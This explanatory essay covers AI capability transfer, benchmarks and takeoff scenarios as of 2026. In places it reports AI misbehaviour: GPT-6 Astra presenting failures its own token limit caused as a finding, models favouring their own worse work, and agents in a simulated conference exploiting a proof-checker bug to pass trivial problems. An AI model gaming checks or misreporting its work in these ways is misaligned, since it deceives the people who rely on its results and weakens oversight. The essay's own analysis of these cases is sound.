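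In a related experiment, Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model several simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. It should have found one law of gravity, but it produced a different wrong law for each system. The model was built for orbits and was not a leading language model, so the result is better evidence about learning from patterns alone than about Claude or GPT-6.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult because old documents often have the wrong dates and scanning introduces errors. One model that was supposed to have no information from after 1930 could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later years.

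There is also too little old text. Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1930, while modern models are trained on trillions. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) did about as well on a set of school science questions as GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019. Failure by such a weak model is almost no evidence of whether a modern one could make the leap, so for now the test can't show that AI lacks this ability.

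A pass would be far more informative, though the judges would need to check how much help the model had. Einstein had published some of the central ideas by 1911, including the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces. A prompt that asked the model to combine those ideas with that geometry would give away much of the discovery. If the model produced a thousand theories and the judges picked out the right one, they would be using knowledge that nobody had in 1911.

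The test is also much too strict as a definition of AGI. Almost nobody alive in 1911 could have discovered general relativity, so a system could fail the test and still be as general as a typical human.

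## Does strength in mathematics carry over to other work?

Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task makes a model better at another. If mathematics transfers strongly, a model that practises proofs will also improve at law and accounting. With weak transfer, developers will have to train for each field separately, and an olympiad score will be a poor predictor of how well a model prepares tax returns.

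Transfer is hard to measure in finished products such as GPT-6 and Claude. Their developers trained them on mathematics, programming and much else, so a good result on a legal task could come from any of it. A cleaner method is to take a smaller model, train it only on mathematics, and see how its other scores change.

### Training on mathematics alone

For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had been through pre-training but not post-training. They trained copies of it on the same maths problems in two ways. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions, limited to those with the right final answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the answer was right.

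They then gave the models twelve tests. Four were in mathematics. Four needed other kinds of reasoning: science questions, programming, planning and medical exam questions. The last four needed little reasoning and covered tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The table shows the average scores.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
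|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 60.0% for the middle figure in the last column, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.

Both methods improved reasoning outside mathematics, but imitation badly damaged the model's other skills. Its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42% after imitation, but was 70% after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 models from other developers. In most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields, though they carried over most in models trained by reinforcement learning.

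One explanation is that reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers and changes little else, whereas imitation pulls every word towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues checked which words became more or less likely after training. Reinforcement learning mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the problem. They also measured how far each method moved the model's internal representations, and on mathematics imitation moved them more than twice as far. But on the tests that need little reasoning, the two methods moved them almost equally far (38.2 against 36.9 on their scale), even though one model had improved and the other had lost more than half its score. So the size of the internal change can't be the whole explanation.

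To compare models, Huan and colleagues calculated a "transferability index":

Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on maths tests)

An index of 100 would mean that the model improved elsewhere by the same proportion as it did at mathematics. The model trained by reinforcement learning had an index of about 80 for other reasoning and 29 for tests that need little reasoning.

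Each of those figures depends heavily on one test. On ACPBench, the planning test, the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of more than 500%. On the other three reasoning tests, it gained between 7% and 37%. Without ACPBench, the reasoning index falls from about 80 to about 15. Without one conversation test, the other index falls from 29 to about 5.

A model that starts at 10.7% may be able to answer more questions than its score reflects but fail to give its answers in a usable form. Almost any practice at answering questions would help with that, and imitation produced the same jump on ACPBench. The programming results are more convincing evidence of transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%, so the gain can't have come just from seeing more worked problems.

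The leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which is the more favourable case for transfer, but it is hard to say how much of the effect would remain in their models. Qwen3-14B-Base had plenty of room to improve at programming, whereas GPT-6 had already been trained on programming on an enormous scale. To measure transfer in a model of that size, OpenAI would have to train it twice, with and without the mathematics, and the second model would be expensive.

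### One factor behind many scores

Finished models that score well on an olympiad mathematics test usually also score well on almost everything else, including science, programming and reading. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single common factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in language models' scores on a set of standard tests.

A common factor is one number per model that helps to predict all of its scores. In the simplest version:

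Score of model m on test b = a<sub>b</sub> + w<sub>b</sub> · g<sub>m</sub> + e<sub>mb</sub>

Here a<sub>b</sub> is the average score on the test, g<sub>m</sub> is how far the model's general level is above or below average, and w<sub>b</sub> is how strongly the test depends on that level. The last term, e<sub>mb</sub>, is the part of the score that the general level doesn't predict. If each unit of g adds 10 points on a maths test and 5 on a law test, a model two units above average should score 20 points above average in maths and 10 in law. If it scores 30 points above average in maths, the extra 10 are e<sub>mb</sub>, a strength specific to that model and test.

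The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses a related method that exam designers developed to compare students who took different exams. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they share few benchmarks.

A large common factor is weak evidence of transfer, because it would appear even if there were no transfer. Children with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Similarly, if a company built ten models in a row, each with twice as much practice in mathematics and twice as much in law as the one before, scores in the two subjects would rise together even if nothing learned in one helped with the other. A statistician would find a nearly perfect common factor in those scores.

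Comparing models with similar overall scores removes much of this problem, and the link with mathematics then looks weaker. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167, even though software is the field where the training experiment found the clearest transfer.

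The successors of these models show a similar split. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Three points on Epoch AI's scale may also mean less than they seem to. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heating. The estimates can also be fragile. When one analyst used a common factor to predict how long a task each model could complete, adding data from a single new model family substantially changed the results.

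The common factor distinguishes a 2026 model from a 2024 one well, but it is much less useful for choosing among this month's leading models for a particular job.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares fields by the time that tasks take people. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. It says nothing about how long the model itself takes, which is usually much less. The estimate comes from a curve:

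P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>)

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average β is about 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

METR first used the method for software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks and added a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

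| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Contest maths, science questions and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's software) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Models that could handle an hour of contest mathematics could manage only a minute or two of ordinary computer use. Poor tools may explain some of this gap. On OSWorld, a computer-use test, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of having to look at it.

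The rates of progress varied too. The horizon for driving doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in contest mathematics doubled roughly every three. At that rate, the horizon in mathematics would grow about a hundredfold in the time the driving horizon took to double. Still, METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

People have tried to use trends in one field to predict progress in another, with mixed success. Two calculations about the 2025 olympiad used reasonable numbers but gave opposite answers. After the olympiad, some argued that METR's software figures had made the gold medal predictable. OpenAI's o3 model could complete 20-minute software tasks 80% of the time. If task length doubled every three months, it would reach 160 minutes after nine months, and olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. A critic started instead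 from Gemini's 50% score on the US olympiad in May 2025 and concluded that models needed another six months.

Models have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The two versions of OSWorld contain different tasks, so these scores don't give a new time horizon, but models are no longer limited to computer tasks of a minute or two.

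Software horizons have become hard to measure because the tests have become too easy for the models. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to more than 20. METR warns in a later version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with the tasks it used. It then built longer, more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

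Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a program can check the result, but were weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

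In 2025, the gap in AI ability was between subjects, such as mathematics and using a computer mouse. The most noticeable gap now is between work that a program can mark and work that it can't.

Even a very long horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that a model could do a job of that length. METR compares its eight-hour tasks to a day's work by a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and who works much more slowly than someone who knows it well. The tasks also come with clear instructions and exact criteria for success. When METR judged a model's work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

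### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

Epoch AI has tested how well models do real work by giving them tasks its own employees do. Its researcher Anson Ho first tried this in February 2026, and AI failed every task. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a larger attempt in *We tried to automate Epoch*, with six models and five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research. They graded the work against the standards a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

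Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65%. Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the successors of both, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

In the research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

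Such faults can lead to false conclusions. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, even though its own token limit had caused them.

In formal mathematics, Lean would reject an argument with a gap like this, but no check caught the gap in Astra's experiment until a person read it. Astra's preference for its own work may limit it even more. A model can solve an open problem despite producing hundreds of bad ideas, as long as something reliably picks out the good one. But a model that can't tell that a colleague's chart is better than its own won't gain much from drawing a hundred more.

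A 65% score doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of a researcher's job, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. For instance, suggesting promising research directions is easier than designing a workable experiment. Someone still has to find and fix everything that fell short, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

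On the other hand, "no model passed any task" makes AI sound less useful than it is, because dropping the tasks AI can do leaves only those it can't do yet. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch's tasks also come from a single research organisation. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web design. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and the AI passes only if its version is at least as good. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

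The best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects when the index began. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1%, nearly twice the score of any earlier model listed by The Decoder. Despite this fast progress, Fable 5 still fell short of a professional on about five freelance projects out of six, even though it scored 41 out of 42 in Cline's olympiad test. The comparison is a little harsh, because many of the projects involve 3D design, animation or sound, which have little to do with mathematics. But it is fair evidence against the idea that olympiad problems are harder than all of this work and that a model able to solve them should find the rest easy.

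### General models at the chessboard

Chess illustrates the same point in reverse, because narrow systems have been superhuman at it for decades while general language models have played it poorly. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for general language models, which had to choose their moves without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4, but the 1997 chess computer Deep Blue would have beaten every entrant. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was eliminated after repeatedly failing to produce legal moves, and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, compared the finalists to casual players.

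At the time, o3 was one of the best models at contest mathematics. Strong chess depends on tracking 32 pieces exactly and recognising a huge number of patterns, and practising algebra probably teaches neither. The tournament shows that a model could be excellent at one classic test of reasoning and poor at another, though it is too old to show how well GPT-6.2 Astra would play.

Tools mostly remove this problem, because an AI agent that can run software could install Stockfish or KataGo and beat any person who was playing normally. Whether a general model is superhuman at these games therefore depends on what it may use, much as whether AlphaFold is superhuman depends on what equipment its human rivals have. An employer would care only about the result, but playing without an engine is the relevant test of what a model learned from its training.

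### What a jagged profile looks like

An average score can hide differences between abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognitive ability into ten areas and weights them equally. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% overall. It got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

Whether 57% is the right summary depends on how the abilities work together. Suppose one system scores 50% on both reasoning and memory, while another scores 100% on reasoning and zero on memory. Both average 50%, but only the first could do a job that needs some of each. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root gives the first system 50% and the second zero. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article reports that a method that penalises uneven profiles lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about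 24%.

By late 2026 the weaknesses had become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Fable 5.2, concludes that the system almost meets this definition.

Some of the tests had little to do with mathematics. Asked to start a business, Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if it had come from a team of business students. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the company.

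Fable also rebuilt a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in its work, but the first version was a dreary course website with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed the problems within minutes once they were pointed out, but it hadn't caught any of them itself. Mollick couldn't always tell whether they came from the model, unclear instructions or a difference in taste.

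### Are the gaps closing?

One view is that gaps like these close as models improve overall. Computer use was far behind mathematics in 2025 but is mostly no longer a glaring weakness. The best score on the freelance projects rose more than sixfold in about eight months, and a chart that once needed a person no longer does. Genewein and colleagues also point out that tasks which still need people would become economic bottlenecks, so companies would be under more pressure to automate them.

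The opposing view is that the gaps show the limits of current training. On this view, models have improved at exactly what their developers could score, which leaves out skills such as choosing a research question or noticing that a website is boring. The benchmarks have the same bias, because a test that is easy to mark is also easy to train on. METR warns that its comparison may overstate progress for this reason, and notes that it hardly covers the main skills of managers or nurses.

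Results from recent research tasks give this view some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best achieved 15% of the improvement the human researchers had found. If mathematical skill were enough for inventing algorithms, this should have been one of the easier tasks for it to transfer to.

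Epoch's November results don't fully fit either view. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's real tasks. They should have done about equally well if judgement simply improved with general ability. Yet Fable 5.2, which was trained with current methods, met about four-fifths of the requirements in work that is mostly hard to mark automatically. Current training can evidently teach some of this judgement, and something other than higher benchmark scores seems to determine how much.

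It would help to know what Anthropic did differently. If it used expert feedback on this kind of work, the result shows that developers can train judgement directly, at some expense, but provides little evidence about transfer. If it mostly added more mathematics and programming, transfer is stronger than the other evidence suggests.

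## What do these wins imply about takeoff?

A fast takeoff would require only an AI good enough at AI research to keep building better successors, not one that is good at everything. Wins in games and mathematics therefore matter to takeoff only if they help predict how good AI will become at AI research, or if that research uses the same skills.

Advances in mathematics sometimes contribute directly to AI development. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a faster method lets them train with less computing time. Genewein and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and tests them, with finding faster multiplication methods and better chip circuits. Skill at Go doesn't help build AI systems, though the methods used to train Go programs do.

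### When would progress run away?

How far AI speeds up its own development depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next three arrive after 8 months, 5.3 months and 3.6 months. The total never passes 36 months, however many generations follow. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

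If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the two effects cancel out and a new generation arrives every 12 months. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows despite the help from AI.

Research usually gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But people take years to train, while a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips to run the copy. Genewein and colleagues say "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, at about the same cost per chip.

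No real process grows without limit. Genewein and colleagues expect some obstacle to make growth level off in an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when. Where it levels off would determine whether a fast takeoff stopped at soft superintelligence or continued to hard superintelligence.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero's success revived an old argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. The argument was about "foom", a scenario in which a single AI project suddenly overtakes the rest of the world.

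Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for rapid takeoff. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that a simple design played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had built it without buying specialised parts from a large market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each field, even narrow AI shouldn't have advanced this way.

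Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Matching humans across a whole economy, he argued, would take complicated combinations of such tools, and most of the effort would go into managing the complexity. He thought the best evidence would come from the broadest AI systems available. If those turned out to be simple, they would support Yudkowsky's position.

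Hanson was right about AlphaGo Zero itself. Its successors mastered more games and some mathematics, but nobody turned one into a general system. But language models, the broadest systems so far, support Yudkowsky's view on simplicity, because one network can handle contracts, computer programs and proofs without a separate module for each. Hanson also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks very unlikely.

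Yudkowsky's dismissal of human knowledge has held up less well. He once told Hanson that "our accumulated skills are crap", and thought AlphaGo Zero confirmed this. But the systems that became general learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Even AlphaProof, the mathematics system most like AlphaZero, started from a language model.

No company has pulled far ahead of the others, either. Google and OpenAI both scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs, which is how Hanson had expected innovation to work.

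Yudkowsky later said that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued. But he also concluded that if AI can pass human level just by growing larger, without redesigning itself, the world might spend some time with systems that are impressive but not yet superintelligent. This makes an immediate intelligence explosion less certain.

### The olympiad bet

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did, tried to find a prediction on which the two clearly disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI built before the contest had to win gold within its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving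 the hardest problem below 4%.

They bet reputation, not money. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano had, so if an AI won gold, he would earn one "bit" of credit, as much as for correctly calling a coin toss that the other person considered 50-50. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

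Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very sudden one, from 30% to 50%. He would take it as a sign that progress depended more on how much effort people put into a problem and less on smooth trends as models grew. It would also count in favour of Yudkowsky's view that the future of AI is hard to predict. But Christiano warned that a jump in Olympiad scores wouldn't show that jumps were likely in fields with heavy investment, because the scores had no earlier trend to extrapolate and few people had worked on theorem proving.

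Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when general models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano's other prediction held, partly on a technicality. In 2024 AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which the human contestants found hardest. But Christiano's rules counted Problem 3 as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year, and AlphaProof failed Problem 3. It also took far longer than the time limit. In 2025 Problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither gold-level model solved it.

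The result is better evidence about how soon AI would improve than about how suddenly. The best scores rose from 28 to 35 to 42 over three successive summers, which is fast but doesn't look like a single leap. By 2025 language models were also attracting enormous investment, so the field was no longer the neglected one Christiano had described. He might reasonably have raised his probability of a hard takeoff by less than he had planned. After the gold medals, one reader of the original exchange admitted losing track of what the disagreement had been about.

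A former jury member for a similar contest had raised another problem with the bet. In a year with suitable questions, a specialised program might win gold mostly by working through equations mechanically. General models won instead, which made the result more relevant to AI research than a win by a specialised program would have been.

### Why one slow step matters

AI could do most of a research project almost instantly and still leave the project only a few times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use, gives the overall speed-up:

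Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster it makes that share.

A 100-day project might spend 60 days on coding and analysis and 40 on experiments and decisions. If AI does the coding and analysis 100 times faster, those 60 days become 0.6, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 40.6 days and is about 2.5 times as fast. If AI could speed up 90 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project would take 10.9 days and be about 9 times as fast.

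| Share that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is very fast, widening the share of the work it can do contributes far more to a takeoff than making it faster, which adds little. Going from excellent to perfect at proofs would therefore contribute less than learning to plan experiments tolerably well.

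The formula assumes that every project needs the same mixture of work as before, but researchers can change the mixture. For example, when code becomes easier to produce, they can write a quick test of an idea instead of spending an afternoon arguing about whether it will work.

Some evidence suggests that they have done this. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of research and code produced. An eightfold rise would then be impossible, so the mixture must have changed.

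Kwa uses a more flexible formula instead:

Increase in a researcher's output = M<sup>β</sup>

M is how many times as much code gets written, and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, a researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. The company's overall progress speeds up less, because it also depends on how many chips are available for experiments. With a commonly discussed weighting of 55% for labour and 45% for computing, 2.8 times the labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

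These estimates could be too high, since AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, software developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. They also thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions. Kwa says some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

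The formula also treats s as fixed, and takeoff depends on whether it is. The Decoder reports that AI sped up coding at Anthropic so much that human review became the bottleneck. But AI can review code too, and if people came to trust its reviews, that bottleneck would shrink and another step would become the slowest. It is harder to automate away the wait for experiments to finish, though a better researcher might need fewer of them.

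Choosing what to do next in research may be getting easier to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test may overstate Claude's advantage, since people are more likely to choose badly at difficult moments. Still, Claude improved in five months at a skill that olympiad problems hardly test.

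### How much AI research does AI do now?

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and the newer figure shows this more clearly. Putting 45 into Kwa's formula gives 6.7 times as much output per researcher and progress about 2.9 times as fast. Outside evaluators found a smaller acceleration, so much of the extra code probably has little value.

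Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more direct measure. It estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, which might be generous to Claude. Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own work to better work by people, and nobody outside Anthropic has shown that these ratings avoid a similar bias.

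The 26% isn't a value for s in Amdahl's law, because Claude also speeds up projects that people lead, by fixing their code or analysing their data, while a project that Claude leads may still wait days for an experiment. If Claude affected only that 26%, research could never become more than 1.35 times as fast.

METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 trying to measure the acceleration. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

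Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the previous 19 months. METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks.

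METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. METR was more confident that extra computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how much presentation can matter. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of its indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

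That difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress is a large change, but it doesn't amount to a fast takeoff. If the pace stays at twice the old one, the next ten years will bring twenty years' worth of progress. If it doubles again every year, they will bring about two thousand years' worth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult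 to detect or rule out in advance. In its early stages, an explosion could look much like ordinary fast growth.

The existing measures also don't show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, or whether people can still oversee the work as it accelerates. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to track both.

### Are checkable skills enough?

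One view is that the skills behind the mathematical wins are enough to start a takeoff, because much of AI research is checkable too. A program can measure how fast a piece of code runs or how many test questions a model gets right. An AI could try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work, and the improved model would then be better at suggesting further ones.

AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning to copy the moves its search found. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models can improve similarly if they spend extra computation on hard questions and the next model is trained on the better answers. METR's finding that progress has doubled on well-specified tasks fits this view.

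A language model can't test a new training method thousands of times at full size, because one large run takes weeks and is very expensive. It has to judge from small experiments which ideas will still work on a large model. Models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, even though the results were easy to measure.

Automatic checks can also fail when AI systems look hard for ways around them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. If this happened in AI research, a company might mistake a model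 that was only better at fooling its tests for a better model.

### Will judgement and experiments set the pace?

Others expect the slow parts of research to remain slow. AI systems that do research will have to wait for their experiments, however fast they think, and Genewein and colleagues expect those experiments to keep getting larger. New chips need factories, and AI can't speed up the chemical reactions inside them without limit.

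This view is more convincing as an argument for a slower takeoff than for no takeoff. Computing power is also growing, by Kwa's estimate about threefold a year, which by itself would raise the input to research by a factor of 1.6 under the weighting above. Better judgement would also get more research out of the same chips. If AI could recognise in advance which half of its experiments were pointless, it could finish the useful half in half the time.

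Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall soon. It places itself on a middle path, where AI makes the work far more efficient but people still decide its direction. According to The Decoder, a company of 100 people on this path could do the work of 10,000 or more. Even then, human decisions would limit the speed of progress.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, one of which is AI improving AI. Developers could also discover a fundamentally different method, organise many AIs into something like a very capable company, or keep scaling up models, data and computing. These routes can run at the same time, and progress on one may help the others. Scaling might produce rapid growth even if AI never became good at choosing research questions.

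Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that might slow or stop progress. Games and mathematics are relevant to some of them and almost irrelevant to others.

| Friction | What might overcome it | Evidence from games and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Data that AI generates, simulations | AlphaZero made all its own data, but AlphaProof still needed human problems |
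| Money, chips and energy run short | Income from AI, greater efficiency | Very little |
| Today's neural networks aren't enough | Extensions or new methods | General models have gone from school problems to famous conjectures |
| Research keeps getting harder | More AI researchers, and better ones | AI has solved problems on which people were stuck |
| AI can't form truly new concepts | Learning from direct experience, or many AIs working together | Some small new ideas, but nothing like relativity |
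| Nobody can test superhuman AI properly | AI that helps to write and mark tests | Strong only where a program can check the answer |
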